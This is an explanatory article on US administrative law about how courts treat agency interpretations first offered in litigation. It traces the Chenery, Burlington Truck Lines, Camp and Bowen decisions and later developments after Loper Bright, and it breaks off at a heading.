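# Deference to Interpretations First Offered in Litigation: Chenery, Bowen, Auer and After-the-Fact Readings of Instructions by AI

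## How courts weigh an agency's reading of the law

In United States administrative law, deference is the weight a court gives to a government agency's reading of the law the agency carries out. An agency is a body, such as the Department of Labor or the Environmental Protection Agency, that Congress has charged with carrying out a statute. American courts have given some respect to executive officials' readings since the early nineteenth century, but how much they give, and to which kinds of reading, has varied a great deal. A *litigating position* is a reading that an agency puts forward in court papers and had not adopted before the lawsuit. Courts usually refuse to defer to one, especially when the agency is using it to defend something it has already done, but there are exceptions, and judges have not always agreed on the reasons for refusing.

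Hubbard imagines a tax case in *Deference to Agency Statutory Interpretations First Advanced in Litigation?* (2013). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sues a taxpayer for failing to report all of her income. The provision is ambiguous, and she owes the money on the IRS's reading but not on her own. The IRS states its reading for the first time in the complaint that opens the suit, yet it asks the judge to defer because it is the agency in charge of the tax code. The taxpayer objects that the IRS is simply the other side in the case and has picked the reading that suits it.

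The tax suit raises only the question of whether the late reading earns any weight, because the IRS has asked the court to decide the dispute and has not yet made a decision that the court could uphold or strike down. Suppose instead that a different agency had the power to rule on such disputes, held a hearing, ordered the taxpayer to pay, and gave a reason. She challenges the order in court, and the agency's lawyers drop the stated reason because it is weak and defend the order with a new reading of the statute. The judge then faces a different question, which is whether the order can stand on a reason that the agency did not give when it issued the order. Under the Chenery rule, named after SEC v. Chenery, it usually cannot.

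These two questions have different consequences. If the order cannot stand on the new reason, the court normally sends the matter back to the agency (a *remand*), and the agency may well reach the same result again with better reasons. If the new reading merely gets no weight, that alone does not lead to a remand. The judge interprets the statute independently and may still agree with the agency.

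### What Congress hands to an agency

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. These usually include making regulations, deciding individual cases, issuing licenses and punishing violations, according to *Chevron Deference* (Barczewski 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer on a doctrine that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Congress's grant of such a power is called a *delegation*. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies work, directs courts to set aside agency actions that go beyond the delegation.

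Congress sometimes delegates interpretive authority to an agency explicitly. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, exempts certain domestic workers who provide companionship to people too old or infirm to care for themselves, and it leaves the Secretary of Labor to define those terms by regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court cited this example in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), along with statutes in which Congress left the agency some discretion by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Much more often, Congress has just written an unclear sentence. Whether such a sentence also delegates authority to the agency matters a great deal, and the Court has at different times said that it does and that it does not.

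The cases involve four kinds of document, which differ in legal force. A statute is a law that Congress has passed. A regulation is a general rule that an agency issues under a statute. It binds the public much as a statute does, provided the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and followed the right procedure. An order settles a particular matter, such as one company's reorganization or one worker's claim for benefits. A brief is a non-binding written argument that lawyers file in court.

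An agency must interpret its statute to do almost anything, but it does not always write the interpretation down. Barczewski points out that an interpretation may be implicit in what an agency did, and that the agency may state it only later, when defending the action in court. The officials may have held that view all along, or the lawyers may have come up with it for the litigation. Judges are wary in large part because the brief will look much the same in either case.

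### How an agency makes its reading known

The most formal route is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments from the public, considers them, and issues a final version with an explanation. Congress meant this process to be quick, but it is slow. Hubbard describes how closer judicial scrutiny in the 1970s and 1980s made it so burdensome that agencies turned more and more to informal methods.

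An agency with the power to adjudicate can also interpret a statute while deciding a case. After hearing the parties and finding the facts, it explains in its decision what it takes the statute to mean, much as courts make law one dispute at a time. An agency that can also issue rules can usually choose between a general rule and a case-by-case approach.

Agencies also issue huge quantities of guidance, such as letters to people who have asked a question, bulletins, manuals and policy statements. Guidance usually involves no public comment and often very little reasoning. Strauss, in *"Deference" Is Too Confusing* (2012), cites a judge's finding from around 1970 that the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division was sending out about 750,000 letter rulings a year. The division's head signed about 10,000 of them.

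Finally, the agency can state its reading in court papers, either as a party or as an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"). As a party, it is suing or defending, and it wins or loses with the judgment. As an amicus, it files a brief in a case between two private litigants to tell the judge how it reads a statute or regulation that it administers. It has no order of its own to defend in that case, so there is less reason to suspect that it invented its reading to protect itself. It may still care a great deal about who wins, since the decision will affect how it can apply the law to everyone else.

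### Controlling deference and persuasive weight

Strauss complains that "deference" sometimes means "obey" and sometimes only "respectfully consider", and he proposes dropping the word. It is too well established to drop, but the distinction is essential. Under *controlling deference*, a court accepts an agency's reasonable reading even if the court would have read the text differently. Under *persuasive weight*, the court interprets the text itself and respects the agency's reading in proportion to the care, consistency and reasoning behind it.

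Strauss compares a court reviewing delegated authority to a referee, who keeps the ball within the lines but does not play the game. An agency acting within those lines may change its view if it explains why, and the new view binds as much as the old one. When an agency's reading has only persuasive weight, however, the judge treats the agency somewhat like an expert witness, who may have helped draft the statute and deals with it every day. The agency's reading is then less persuasive if it keeps changing.

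The outcome of the tax case depends largely on which of these the IRS can claim. With controlling deference, it wins as long as the provision is ambiguous and its reading is reasonable. With persuasive weight, as Hubbard sets out the test, the IRS must convince the judge that it has expertise, that it used that expertise to arrive at this reading, and that the reading is persuasive. With neither, it has to win the argument like any other litigant. A reading that first appears in a complaint is weak on the second point of Hubbard's test, because a complaint is poor evidence that the agency's specialists, rather than its trial lawyers, worked it out.

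Courts considered timing long before modern agencies existed. In Loper Bright, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that in the nineteenth century it gave the most respect to executive readings that officials had adopted around the time the statute passed and had kept since. A position that an agency first takes in a lawsuit decades later meets neither condition.

### The basic tests

Persuasive weight is also called Skidmore weight, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven workers at a Texas packing plant had agreed to spend three and a half to four nights a week in or near the company's fire hall in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare, and the men passed the time sleeping or amusing themselves. They sued for overtime. Congress had left such disputes to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator to enforce the wage law, and he had published a bulletin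 on when waiting counts as work. None of the bulletin's examples matched the fire hall. In an amicus brief, the Administrator applied his general tests to the case and concluded that the hours spent sleeping and eating did not count as work, but the rest of the on-call time did.

The Court held that judges could properly consult the Administrator's views as a body of experience but were not bound by them. How much weight a view deserves depends on how thoroughly the agency considered it, how sound the reasoning is, whether it fits what the agency said earlier and later, and anything else that gives it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The trial court had made an error of law by assuming that waiting could not be work, so the Court sent the case back for reconsideration. Because no agency order was at stake, the only question about the Administrator's view was how much weight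 to give it. He gave his conclusion about this fire hall in a brief, but the tests behind it were already in print.

Only a year later, the Court adopted a firmer rule for regulations, under which an agency's reading of its own regulation controls unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the text. This is now called *Auer deference*, after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), in which the agency had stated its reading in an amicus brief. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) narrowed the rule. A judge must now first make a serious attempt to settle the meaning from the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose. If real doubt remains, the agency's reading must still be reasonable, and the judge must consider its character and context before letting it control.

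It is unsettled whether Auer deference survives the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright. Squitieri's *Auer after Loper Bright* presents the argument that it is already dead because, like Chevron deference, it makes judges follow an agency's legal conclusions instead of their own. The paper contrasts this with a more technical reading based on Kisor. The Court has since heard a case on a similar doctrine, deference to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. The United States (2026) argued in its brief that courts must often still defer to that commentary. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that at oral argument in October 2026 the justices seemed skeptical of the case for ending the practice, and some wondered whether thousands of defendants would ask for new sentences.

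The Supreme Court established controlling deference to agencies' readings of statutes in Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council in 1984, and overruled that decision on June 28, 2024, in Loper Bright. Most of the cases on litigating positions date from the forty years in between, so following them requires knowing the Chevron test. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source, which let a company add a polluting unit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group argued that the individual units had to count as well. The Court upheld the agency, and its reasoning became a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question, in which case Congress's answer prevailed. If the statute was silent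 or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency.

Barczewski finds three justifications for deference in the *Chevron* opinion: the agency knew the subject better than judges did, it belonged to a politically accountable branch of government, and Congress had delegated the choice to it by leaving the gap. The third reason was new. According to *Chevron's Domain* (Merrill and Hickman 2001), courts before 1984 had to defer only where Congress had expressly given an agency the power to define a term or to prescribe how to carry out a provision. *Chevron* treated every gap and ambiguity as an implied grant of the same power. Forty years later the Court rejected that view, reasoning that an ambiguity may be just an oversight. An agency can still have discretion under a statute, but only if the court, reading the statute for itself, finds that Congress granted it.

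Chevron had left it unclear which agency pronouncements qualified for deference. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question in *United States v. Mead Corporation* (2001), a dispute over day planners. The Customs Service had let Mead's ring-bound planners in duty-free for several years. In 1993 it sent the company a letter reclassifying them as bound diaries, which carried a 4 percent tariff. Customs wanted controlling deference for the letter. But 46 Customs offices were issuing between 10,000 and 15,000 such letters a year, mostly with little or no reasoning, and other importers could not rely on them. The Court held that Chevron applied only where Congress had delegated authority to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that authority in producing the reading. The letter failed this test but could still receive whatever respect it merited under Skidmore, and the Court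 sent the case back for the lower courts to decide how much.

Justice Scalia, the only dissenter, thought this would cause confusion. In his view an agency's authoritative reading deserved Chevron deference or none, and a sliding scale of respect would leave litigants unable to predict how courts would rule. Now that Chevron is gone, an agency that cannot point to a delegation can claim only persuasive weight for its reading. Courts may rely on that weight more heavily, as the Congressional Research Service suggested in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, and Zaic (2026) considers Skidmore more important now than ever before. Some readings, however, get little weight. The Court in Mead described judicial responses ranging from great respect to near indifference, and its example of near indifference was Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital, in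 which the agency had first offered its reading in a litigation brief.

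## SEC v. Chenery (1943 and 1947): an order is judged on the reasons given for it

The refusal in Bowen grew out of an older rule, which the Supreme Court had worked out in a dispute over preferred stock. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943) concerned the Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company that owned shares in water, gas, electric and other companies in thirteen states and one foreign country. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, such a company could reorganize voluntarily only if the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, found its plan "fair and equitable" to the people affected.

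Federal's managers controlled it through a special class of voting shares, called Class B. In November 1937 they proposed a reorganization that gave Class B a stake in the new company. The Commission objected, and they withdrew that plan and two later ones. Their fourth plan, in March 1940, cancelled the Class B shares and gave nearly all of the new company to the holders of preferred stock. Between November 1937 and June 1940 the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers on the open market, and they freely admitted that they were trying to protect their interest in the company. According to the federal appeals court in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1946), these purchases would have carried 7.4 percent of the votes in the new company. Preferred shares that the managers had bought before the first plan would have added another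 2.7 percent.

The Commission found no fraud and conceded that "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price" characterized the transactions. It still refused to let the managers convert these shares as the roughly 6,000 other preferred stockholders could. The managers were fiduciaries, people who owe a duty of loyalty because others depend on them, and the Commission believed fiduciaries should not trade in a company's stock while its reorganization is pending. In September 1941 it approved an amended plan that required the managers to surrender the shares to the company at cost plus 4 percent interest.

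How much this cost the managers depends on how one values the new stock. Justice Black, who thought the Commission was right, noted that they had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million. The D.C. Circuit valued the shares at about $395,000, using the Commission's estimate of the probable market price, $5 a share. At that price, the managers would have gained little more than the interest they had lost while waiting.

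### The reasoning of 1943

The Commission had based its order on equity, the judge-made principles that courts apply to trustees, among others. A trustee may not buy the property held in trust, even at a fair price, and the Commission applied the same restriction to managers by analogy. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the Court, reviewed the precedents. One involved a scheme to defraud creditors, and others involved trustees in the strict sense. None barred officers and directors from trading in their company's stock merely because of their positions, and by this stage the Commission conceded that the courts imposed no such duty.

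The Commission's lawyers also argued that managers largely control the timing and course of a reorganization, so the fairness of any single purchase is irrelevant. They said the Commission knew this from its long experience with reorganizations. Frankfurter agreed that the 1935 Act gave the Commission broad power to protect investors, that it could set stricter standards than the courts had, and that some abuses might be subtle enough to need a flat prohibition. But the Commission had not made that judgment when it issued the order. It had said that it was following the courts and did not intend to go further.

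When an appeals court reviews a trial court, it usually affirms a correct result even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason. It can supply the right reason itself, and it would be wasteful to send the case back just so the judge could enter the same judgment again. Frankfurter left that practice in place but noted that if the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and the jury has not found it, the appeals judges cannot find it in the jury's place.

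He thought the same applied to agencies. Congress had left it to the Commission, not the courts, to decide whether managers should be free to trade during a reorganization. Judges who upheld the order on the lawyers' theory would be making that decision themselves, and he wrote that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". The principle protects agencies as well as the people they regulate, since it also stops judges from striking down an order just because they prefer a different policy.

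Frankfurter also had a practical reason for wanting to know the actual grounds. A court must leave a policy judgment alone if Congress entrusted it to the agency, but it must set aside an order that rests on a mistake about the law. It cannot tell whether an order is one or the other until it knows why the agency acted. The Commission had misread the law, so the Court sent the matter back for the Commission to reconsider.

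The comparison with a jury works only for questions that the agency, not the court, may decide. Ridgway and Ames (2018) argue that appeals courts have overlooked this limit and send cases back to agencies too readily. Whether the rule covers pure questions of law is still disputed.

### The same order for new reasons

After the remand, the reorganized company asked the Commission to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's. In February 1945 the Commission refused without taking new evidence. The managers would still get back only what they had paid, plus interest.

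This time the Commission relied on the 1935 Act and its own experience. It reasoned that a holding company's managers choose the dividend and accounting policies that affect the price of its stock. In a voluntary reorganization they also draft the plan, can amend it whenever they like, and may learn early what the Commission thinks of it. Managers who are buying stock at the same time have a reason to use these powers to encourage the public to sell at a low price. The Commission did not accuse Federal's managers of doing so. It said that an outsider could hardly ever prove or disprove such conduct, and that the conflict of interest was enough to keep it from finding the plan fair.

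The D.C. Circuit reversed the Commission again in 1946. It thought the new view differed from the old one "in no substantial respect", and that the Commission was still penalizing honest purchases under a standard nobody had announced beforehand. It read the 1943 opinion as forbidding this.

In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission. Justice Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote for the majority that the first decision had held only that the order could not stand on the reasons the Commission had then given. That decision had left open what the Commission might decide once it applied the statute, and the Commission's legal error had not given the managers a right to the new stock. Because the new order rested on the kind of policy judgment Congress had assigned to the Commission, the Court upheld it without asking whether the policy was wise. Murphy repeated that a court must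 judge an order on the reasons the agency gave for it, and added that the agency must state them clearly enough that the court does not have to guess.

In the 1947 case, the managers also argued that the Commission, which had no general rule against such purchases, could adopt one only for the future. The Court held that an agency may announce a new standard while deciding a case and apply it to the parties, as long as the harm of applying it retroactively does not outweigh the harm of letting the conduct stand. Lawyers call the two decisions Chenery I and Chenery II, and one can accept either without the other. Lawson and Postell (2024) attack Chenery II, noting that only four justices signed the opinion, but they do not question the rule about reasons in Chenery I.

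### Is a remand an empty formality?

Justice Black had already raised this objection in his 1943 dissent. Because the majority agreed that the Commission had the power to do what it did, he expected the remand to produce only "more words". The 1945 order seems to confirm his prediction. Justice Jackson, dissenting in 1947, pointed out that the order, the evidence and the legislation had not changed, and he called judicial review on such terms "a hopeless formality for the litigant". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem that the majority itself acknowledged the Commission had never faced.

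But Jackson's main complaint was that no law had prohibited the purchases when the managers made them. He did not think the Commission could take away their stock without such a law, however well it explained itself. If he was right, the managers should have won. Someone can share this objection to Chenery II and still want agencies to stand by their own reasons. Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, joined Jackson's dissent.

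Black's version is harder to answer. The reasons the Commission gave in 1945 closely resemble what its lawyers had argued in 1943, so the lawyers had evidently understood their client well. But the Commission also added limits that would matter to the next company that reorganized, and that a court could not safely have written for it. It declined to adopt a general ban, and it noted that surrender at cost would be the wrong remedy if a manager had paid more than the new stock was worth, and that incidental purchases might need no special treatment.

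The remand also changed who was responsible for the policy. In 1941 the Commission had attributed the result to the courts, but in 1945 it had to defend the result as its own choice. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) treats this as the main point of the rule. Courts often uphold a statute on grounds that Congress never stated, but the paper argues that an agency exercises delegated power, and that Congress may delegate it only if the agency must state its grounds for using it. This requirement ensures that politically accountable officials, and not just their lawyers, have accepted the reasons.

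There is little evidence on what happens after remands. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, describes a dispute that went to the D.C. Circuit at least twice and ended with nothing changed. It also cites Schuck and Elliott's study of cases from the 1980s, which found that agencies made major changes after 40 percent of remands. The figure is old, and a major change may still leave the challenger unhappy, but it is much too high for remands in general to be a formality. Remands may also matter beyond the individual case. Walker (2019) points out that when an agency decides huge numbers of cases, most never reach a federal court, and judges can use the few that do to raise problems that affect the rest.

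The objection is strongest when everybody knows what the agency will do. Judge Patricia Wald, quoted in *Chenery Unmasked* (2012), said that if she relaxed any part of the requirement of reasoned decisions, she would let government lawyers offer new explanations that the agency would plainly be happy to adopt. In *Chenery in the Trenches*, published in Notice & Comment, Nicholas Bagley reports that every federal appeals court upholds some defective decisions when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again.

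*Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023) involved a former bank chief whom the agency had removed from office, barred from banking and fined $125,000. The appeals court found two legal errors but upheld the sanctions because it thought another round of proceedings would be "an idle and useless formality". The Supreme Court reversed. *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order* (Howe, 2023) reported that by then even the government agreed the case should have gone back to the agency. A court could skip the remand if the law had required the agency to reach the same result, but here the agency had been free to choose a different sanction or none.

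The Supreme Court softened the *Chenery* rule a little in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids that their marketing plans would be critical to their applications, then rejected the applications without considering the plans. Its lawyers argued that the error was harmless because the agency had since considered very similar plans from other companies and rejected those companies' applications too. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of whether an error was prejudicial. The justices acknowledged that this requirement is in tension with the *Chenery* rule and that they were not offering a complete solution.

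They did say that a remand is pointless when the error clearly did not affect the decision, as when one of many factual findings is wrong. Otherwise they agreed with Judge Friendly's *Chenery Revisited* (1969) that a court should generally send the case back even if it sees a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result by better reasoning.

Bagley would go further. In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, published in Notice & Comment, he argues that excusing more errors would hardly make officials careless, since few would count on a lawyer to rescue a flawed decision years later. *Chenery Unmasked* proposes replacing the categorical rule with a test of reasonableness, arguing that courts already get around the rule. The case for predicting outcomes is good where an agency has little real choice, but much weaker for discretionary decisions, and judges may be tempted to guess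 in either direction. Walker (2015) reviewed more than 400 published immigration decisions and found that courts which refused to remand seemed to do so when they believed the immigrant deserved to win.

### Burlington Truck Lines and the agency's lawyers

In Chenery the Court worried mainly about judges doing the agency's job. The Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc., et al. v. United States et al* (1962) applied the same rule to the agency's lawyers and gave it the wording that courts still use.

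Twelve small trucking companies in Nebraska had been resisting the Teamsters union. They depended on larger, unionized carriers to take their freight beyond the state. The larger carriers' contracts with the union let employees refuse to handle goods from any firm involved in a labor dispute, and starting in May 1956, many of these carriers stopped exchanging freight with the small companies. In response, the small companies formed a new company, which asked the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal regulator of trucking, for permission to carry the freight itself.

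The ICC had two main remedies. It could license the new company or order the existing carriers to stop refusing freight. Two hearing examiners recommended turning down the company's applications, but the ICC granted it routes from Omaha to Chicago and to Kansas City and St. Louis. This would permanently take business from the existing carriers, including some that had gone on accepting the freight. The ICC explained its choice only by saying that a license was one effective method and that the availability of others did not change the situation.

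The ICC's lawyers argued in the Supreme Court that an order to the existing carriers would not have worked. Justice White answered that the ICC had never found this. He wrote that courts "may not accept appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action". A *post hoc rationalization* is a reason given after an action to defend it that was not the agency's ground for acting. He warned against courts substituting their own "or counsel's discretion" for the agency's.

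He also explained, at greater length, that the evidence did not support the lawyers' claim. The lawyers argued that carriers who obeyed such an order might face labor trouble severe enough to shut them down, but the ICC had itself described the carriers' fears of union reprisals as greatly exaggerated in its findings. The Court might have upheld the license on the lawyers' argument if it had asked only whether the argument sounded plausible.

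The Court set the order aside and returned the case to the ICC. It was not inviting the ICC to reissue the same order with a longer explanation. Congress had restricted such boycott agreements in 1959, four months after the ICC's decision, and four justices wrote separately that any remedy still needed would have to be a limited order to the existing carriers.

In 1971, in a case about a highway through a public park, the Supreme Court extended White's phrase from lawyers' arguments to affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. The question of whether it also covers explanations that an agency's own head gives after the fact later arose in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents. But the lawyers in Burlington were supplying a reason for a choice of remedy, and the Court did not apply the same distrust to a lawyer's reading of a statute until Bowen.

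## Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988): no deference to a convenient litigating position

Lawyers usually cite *Bowen* for refusing deference to counsel's reading of a statute, but much of the reasoning appeared earlier in the Supreme Court's *Investment Company Institute v. Camp* (1971). The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, had allowed First National City Bank of New York to run an investment fund. Customers contributed between $10,000 and $500,000 each. The bank pooled the money, bought stocks, and gave customers "units of participation" that they could redeem freely. Mutual fund companies, which now had to compete with a bank, sued.

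They relied on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from the securities business. A national bank could not underwrite securities or buy stock for its own account, and a firm that sold securities could not also take deposits. Until 1962 the Federal Reserve Board regulated most of the trust business of national banks, and it prohibited funds of this kind. Congress then gave the job to the Comptroller without changing the substantive law. In 1963 he issued a regulation permitting the funds, and in 1965 he approved First National's plan promptly after the bank submitted it.

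The Court said that it would normally give great weight to the Comptroller's reasonable reading of the banking laws, but he had issued the regulation without any explanation, and his later report to Congress did not mention the Glass-Steagall prohibitions. In 1965 he and a deputy had published a law review article arguing that the Act did not apply to banks' common trust funds, but that argument depended on a tax exemption for which First National's fund did not qualify. In court, his lawyers argued instead that the units of participation were not "securities" under the Act.

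Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, praised the lawyers' "great professional competence" but gave their reading no deference. The Court interpreted the Act for itself and held that a bank could not operate such a fund. It had sent Chenery back because the Commission still had a choice to make, but here, on the Court's reading, Congress had already made the choice.

### Why the official and not the lawyer

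Stewart quoted Burlington Truck Lines on post hoc rationalizations and added that Congress had delegated the job of elaborating the banking laws "to the administrative official and not to appellate counsel". If courts defer because Congress chose a particular official to work out what a statute requires, they have no reason to defer until that official has done so. This argument applies even though a lawyer may well come up with a better reading than the Comptroller would have.

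He added that the official, unlike counsel, has expertise that can help a court understand what Congress meant. Finally, Stewart argued that the Comptroller should satisfy himself that a new power for banks is legal before granting it. If the Comptroller considers the question only afterwards, Stewart warned, the "momentum generated by initial approval" may seriously impair the enforcement of the law.

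An official could meet the first of these objections by personally adopting the lawyers' reading, and could partly meet the second by having the agency's specialists write the brief. Neither step would help with the third, because once a bank is running a fund and taking customers' money, the official who approved it is under pressure to find it legal, no matter who writes the brief. The Court did not have to rank its reasons in Camp, since all of them counted against the Comptroller.

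The Court wanted a position that the Comptroller had expressly stated as an administrator. His approval of the funds shows only that he concluded the Act permitted them. It doesn't show how he interpreted the Act's words, and the article and the brief contain two different interpretations.

### A rule reissued for the past

The Supreme Court case *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) arose from a formula for hospital wages. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, then paid hospitals the "reasonable cost" of treating its patients. In 1972 Congress authorized the Secretary of Health and Human Services to limit the costs Medicare would recognize as reasonable. The limits came to include a wage index because pay varies from place to place. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Georgetown University Hospital v. Bowen* (1987), a hospital's index was the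 average hospital wage in its area divided by the national average.

On June 30, 1981, the Secretary removed federally owned hospitals from the calculation, starting the next day. Those hospitals typically paid national rates, which poorly reflected local wages. The Secretary considered the change minor and technical and did not invite public comment. Hospitals in the Washington area sued, and on April 29, 1983, a district court struck down the new index because the Administrative Procedure Act required notice and comment. The Secretary appealed, dropped the appeal that September, and paid the hospitals under the old index.

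In February 1984 the Secretary proposed the 1981 index again, this time asking for comments, and issued it in final form on November 26, 1984. Congress had changed the payment system in the meantime, so the reissued rule applied only to a past 15-month period beginning July 1, 1981. The Secretary used it to take back over $2 million from seven hospitals, which left them where they would have been if they had never won their first lawsuit.

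The government argued that this was fair. Its lawyer told the Supreme Court in October 1988 that the index had gone up in 234 areas and down in only 67. He added that the seven hospitals had incurred their costs while the 1981 rule was in place, so they could not complain of surprise. The hospitals' lawyer answered that the Secretary had already settled almost every other hospital's account using the 1981 index, so those hospitals did not need a retroactive rule to protect them.

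The Court held that the Secretary had no power to issue the rule, so it did not choose between these arguments. Justice Kennedy wrote for a unanimous Court that an agency's general authority to make rules does not include the power to make retroactive ones unless Congress expressly grants it.

The Secretary's lawyers had also relied on Chenery II, in which the Court upheld the Securities and Exchange Commission's second order. Justice Scalia answered in a concurrence that the Commission had been deciding a particular case, which normally means applying law to past events. The Secretary had instead issued a general rule, which the Administrative Procedure Act defines as a statement of "future effect". The D.C. Circuit had reasoned that if retroactive rules were allowed, an agency could ignore the requirement of public comment, lose in court, and reissue the rule with a retroactive date.

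### The clause on corrective adjustments

The government's lawyers argued that Congress had expressly granted the power in clause (ii), a provision dating from the original Medicare Act of 1965. Clause (ii) requires the Secretary's regulations to "provide for the making of suitable retroactive corrective adjustments" when, for "a provider of services" in any fiscal period, the total reimbursement "produced by the methods of determining costs" proves to be inadequate or excessive. The lawyers argued that the 1984 rule was such an adjustment.

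Justice Kennedy found that the wording of clause (ii) ruled out retroactive regulations, although the clause contains the word "retroactive" and three federal appeals courts had held that it allowed them. The surrounding provisions refer to "providers", while clause (ii) refers to "a provider", which suggests an inquiry into one hospital's accounts. He also could not see how the Secretary could correct the total paid to a hospital without examining what that hospital had spent.

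The government's reading also made the sentence awkward. Congress had told the Secretary to issue regulations that provide for adjustments. If an adjustment could itself be a regulation, Congress had required regulations that provide for more regulations, and Kennedy thought it would have said so openly if it had meant something so strange. Finally, the adjustments are supposed to correct the amount that the Secretary's methods produce. The government conceded that the cost limits were one of those methods, so the 1984 rule changed a method rather than correcting the amount it produced.

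Kennedy concluded that the structure and language of the statute "require" this reading, which should have ended the matter at the first step of the Chevron test. The Secretary would have lost even if the 1984 notice had included his reading and carefully defended it. The opinion's discussion of deference is therefore an additional reason for a result the text had already produced, and one could argue that it is not binding. Appeals courts have nonetheless relied on it, although Hubbard argues that it concerns only controlling deference and that courts can still give a litigating position persuasive weight.

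### Four objections in one paragraph

The Secretary claimed deference under Chevron and two similar cases. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in one paragraph that combines several objections.

One reason for refusing deference was that the reading was new. The Court noted that the Secretary had not described the 1984 rule as a corrective adjustment before this litigation. The D.C. Circuit had explained in more detail that the Secretary issued the rule under the 1972 provision on cost limits and first invoked clause (ii) in the district court. The final notice in 1984 had instead defended the rule as not truly retroactive, because hospitals had known since 1981 that the Secretary intended to exclude federal wages. The lawyers were thus replacing the agency's stated reason, not just supplying one where it had given none. A strict application of the Chenery rule might have kept clause (ii)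 out of the case entirely, but the justices considered the argument and gave it no deference.

No regulation, ruling or practice supported the reading either. The regulations that the Secretary issued soon after Congress created Medicare did provide for retroactive corrective adjustments, but these left the Secretary's payment formula unchanged. Medicare paid hospitals during the year based on estimates, and the two sides settled the difference after the year ended, when the hospital submitted its actual figures. If a hospital had received $10 million in estimated payments and the formula, applied to the actual figures, came to $9.5 million, the hospital would return $500,000. This procedure did not change in any important way between 1967 and 1983.

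The reading also came from counsel. Kennedy quoted Camp's statement about the official and appellate counsel, and described Camp as a case where the agency itself had taken no position on the question.

Finally, the Secretary had argued the opposite in earlier cases. In a case the Ninth Circuit decided in 1985, the Secretary argued that clause (ii) "merely contemplates a year-end balancing" of the monthly payments against the total due. The government had taken the same narrow view in a 1976 case. The hospitals' lawyer told the Supreme Court that the Secretary was making this argument in court when the 1984 rule came out, and so could not have cited clause (ii) in the rule's preamble in good faith.

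The reading may not have been as new as it seemed. At the argument in Bowen, Justice Kennedy asked whether the Secretary had once used clause (ii) to issue regulations recapturing depreciation, which means taking back earlier payments for the wear on hospitals' buildings and equipment. The hospitals' lawyer said no, and that he had recently checked the preambles. In 1993 a lawyer for a different group of hospitals told the Supreme Court that the Secretary had cited the clause for that purpose. Each lawyer's answer helped his or her own client. If the second lawyer was right, Kennedy exaggerated when he called the government's position "wholly unsupported".

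### Which objections were essential?

The Supreme Court did not say whether any one of these objections would have been enough by itself, but the order of Kennedy's reasoning indicates that the general refusal to defer did not depend on the Secretary's contradictory arguments. Kennedy first wrote that the Court had never given Chevron deference to litigating positions "wholly unsupported by regulations, rulings, or administrative practice". He then wrote, "Even if we were to sanction departure from this principle in some cases", and said this would not be such a case. He brought up the contradictory arguments only after that, as his reason for not making an exception. Camp confirms this reading, since the Court refused to defer there without finding that the Comptroller had ever argued the opposite.

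The hedge leaves room for deference to a reading that no regulation supports but that is, in Kennedy's words, "reasoned and consistent". He gave no example, but a plausible one would be an agency that has argued for the same reading in lawsuits for years without ever putting it in a regulation. The agency would still have to overcome Camp's argument about delegation, perhaps by showing that the responsible official had approved the position.

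A reading cannot be disqualified just because it comes from counsel, because lawyers present every reading that an agency defends in court, including those in its oldest regulations. The objection works only if the agency itself has not decided on the reading its lawyers offer.

Novelty is harder to separate from lack of support, because a new reading seldom has a regulation behind it. But an agency can adopt a new reading in a new regulation, and under Chevron it could claim controlling deference for it. An agency can also follow an unwritten reading for years before its lawyers first state it in a brief. Kennedy listed administrative practice among the things that could support a litigating position, which suggests that such a reading might qualify, though Camp's requirement of an express position suggests otherwise.

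Lack of support therefore seems to have mattered most. Under Bowen, it is enough to defeat a claim to Chevron deference, unless a court makes one of the exceptions that Kennedy left open.

Kennedy also seemed to object to the reading's convenience. He wrote that deference to "nothing more than an agency's convenient litigating position" would be "entirely inappropriate", and the Secretary needed this reading to keep the $2 million. But Kennedy did not explain how much convenience counts when a reading has proper support. Neither Camp nor Bowen could test that question separately, because in both cases the agency was defending its own past action with a reading it had not adopted beforehand.

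Bowen also left open whether an agency loses deference by contradicting itself when its regulations support its current reading. The Court had a chance to answer that question five years later, in a dispute over clause (ii).

### The Secretary returns to the older reading

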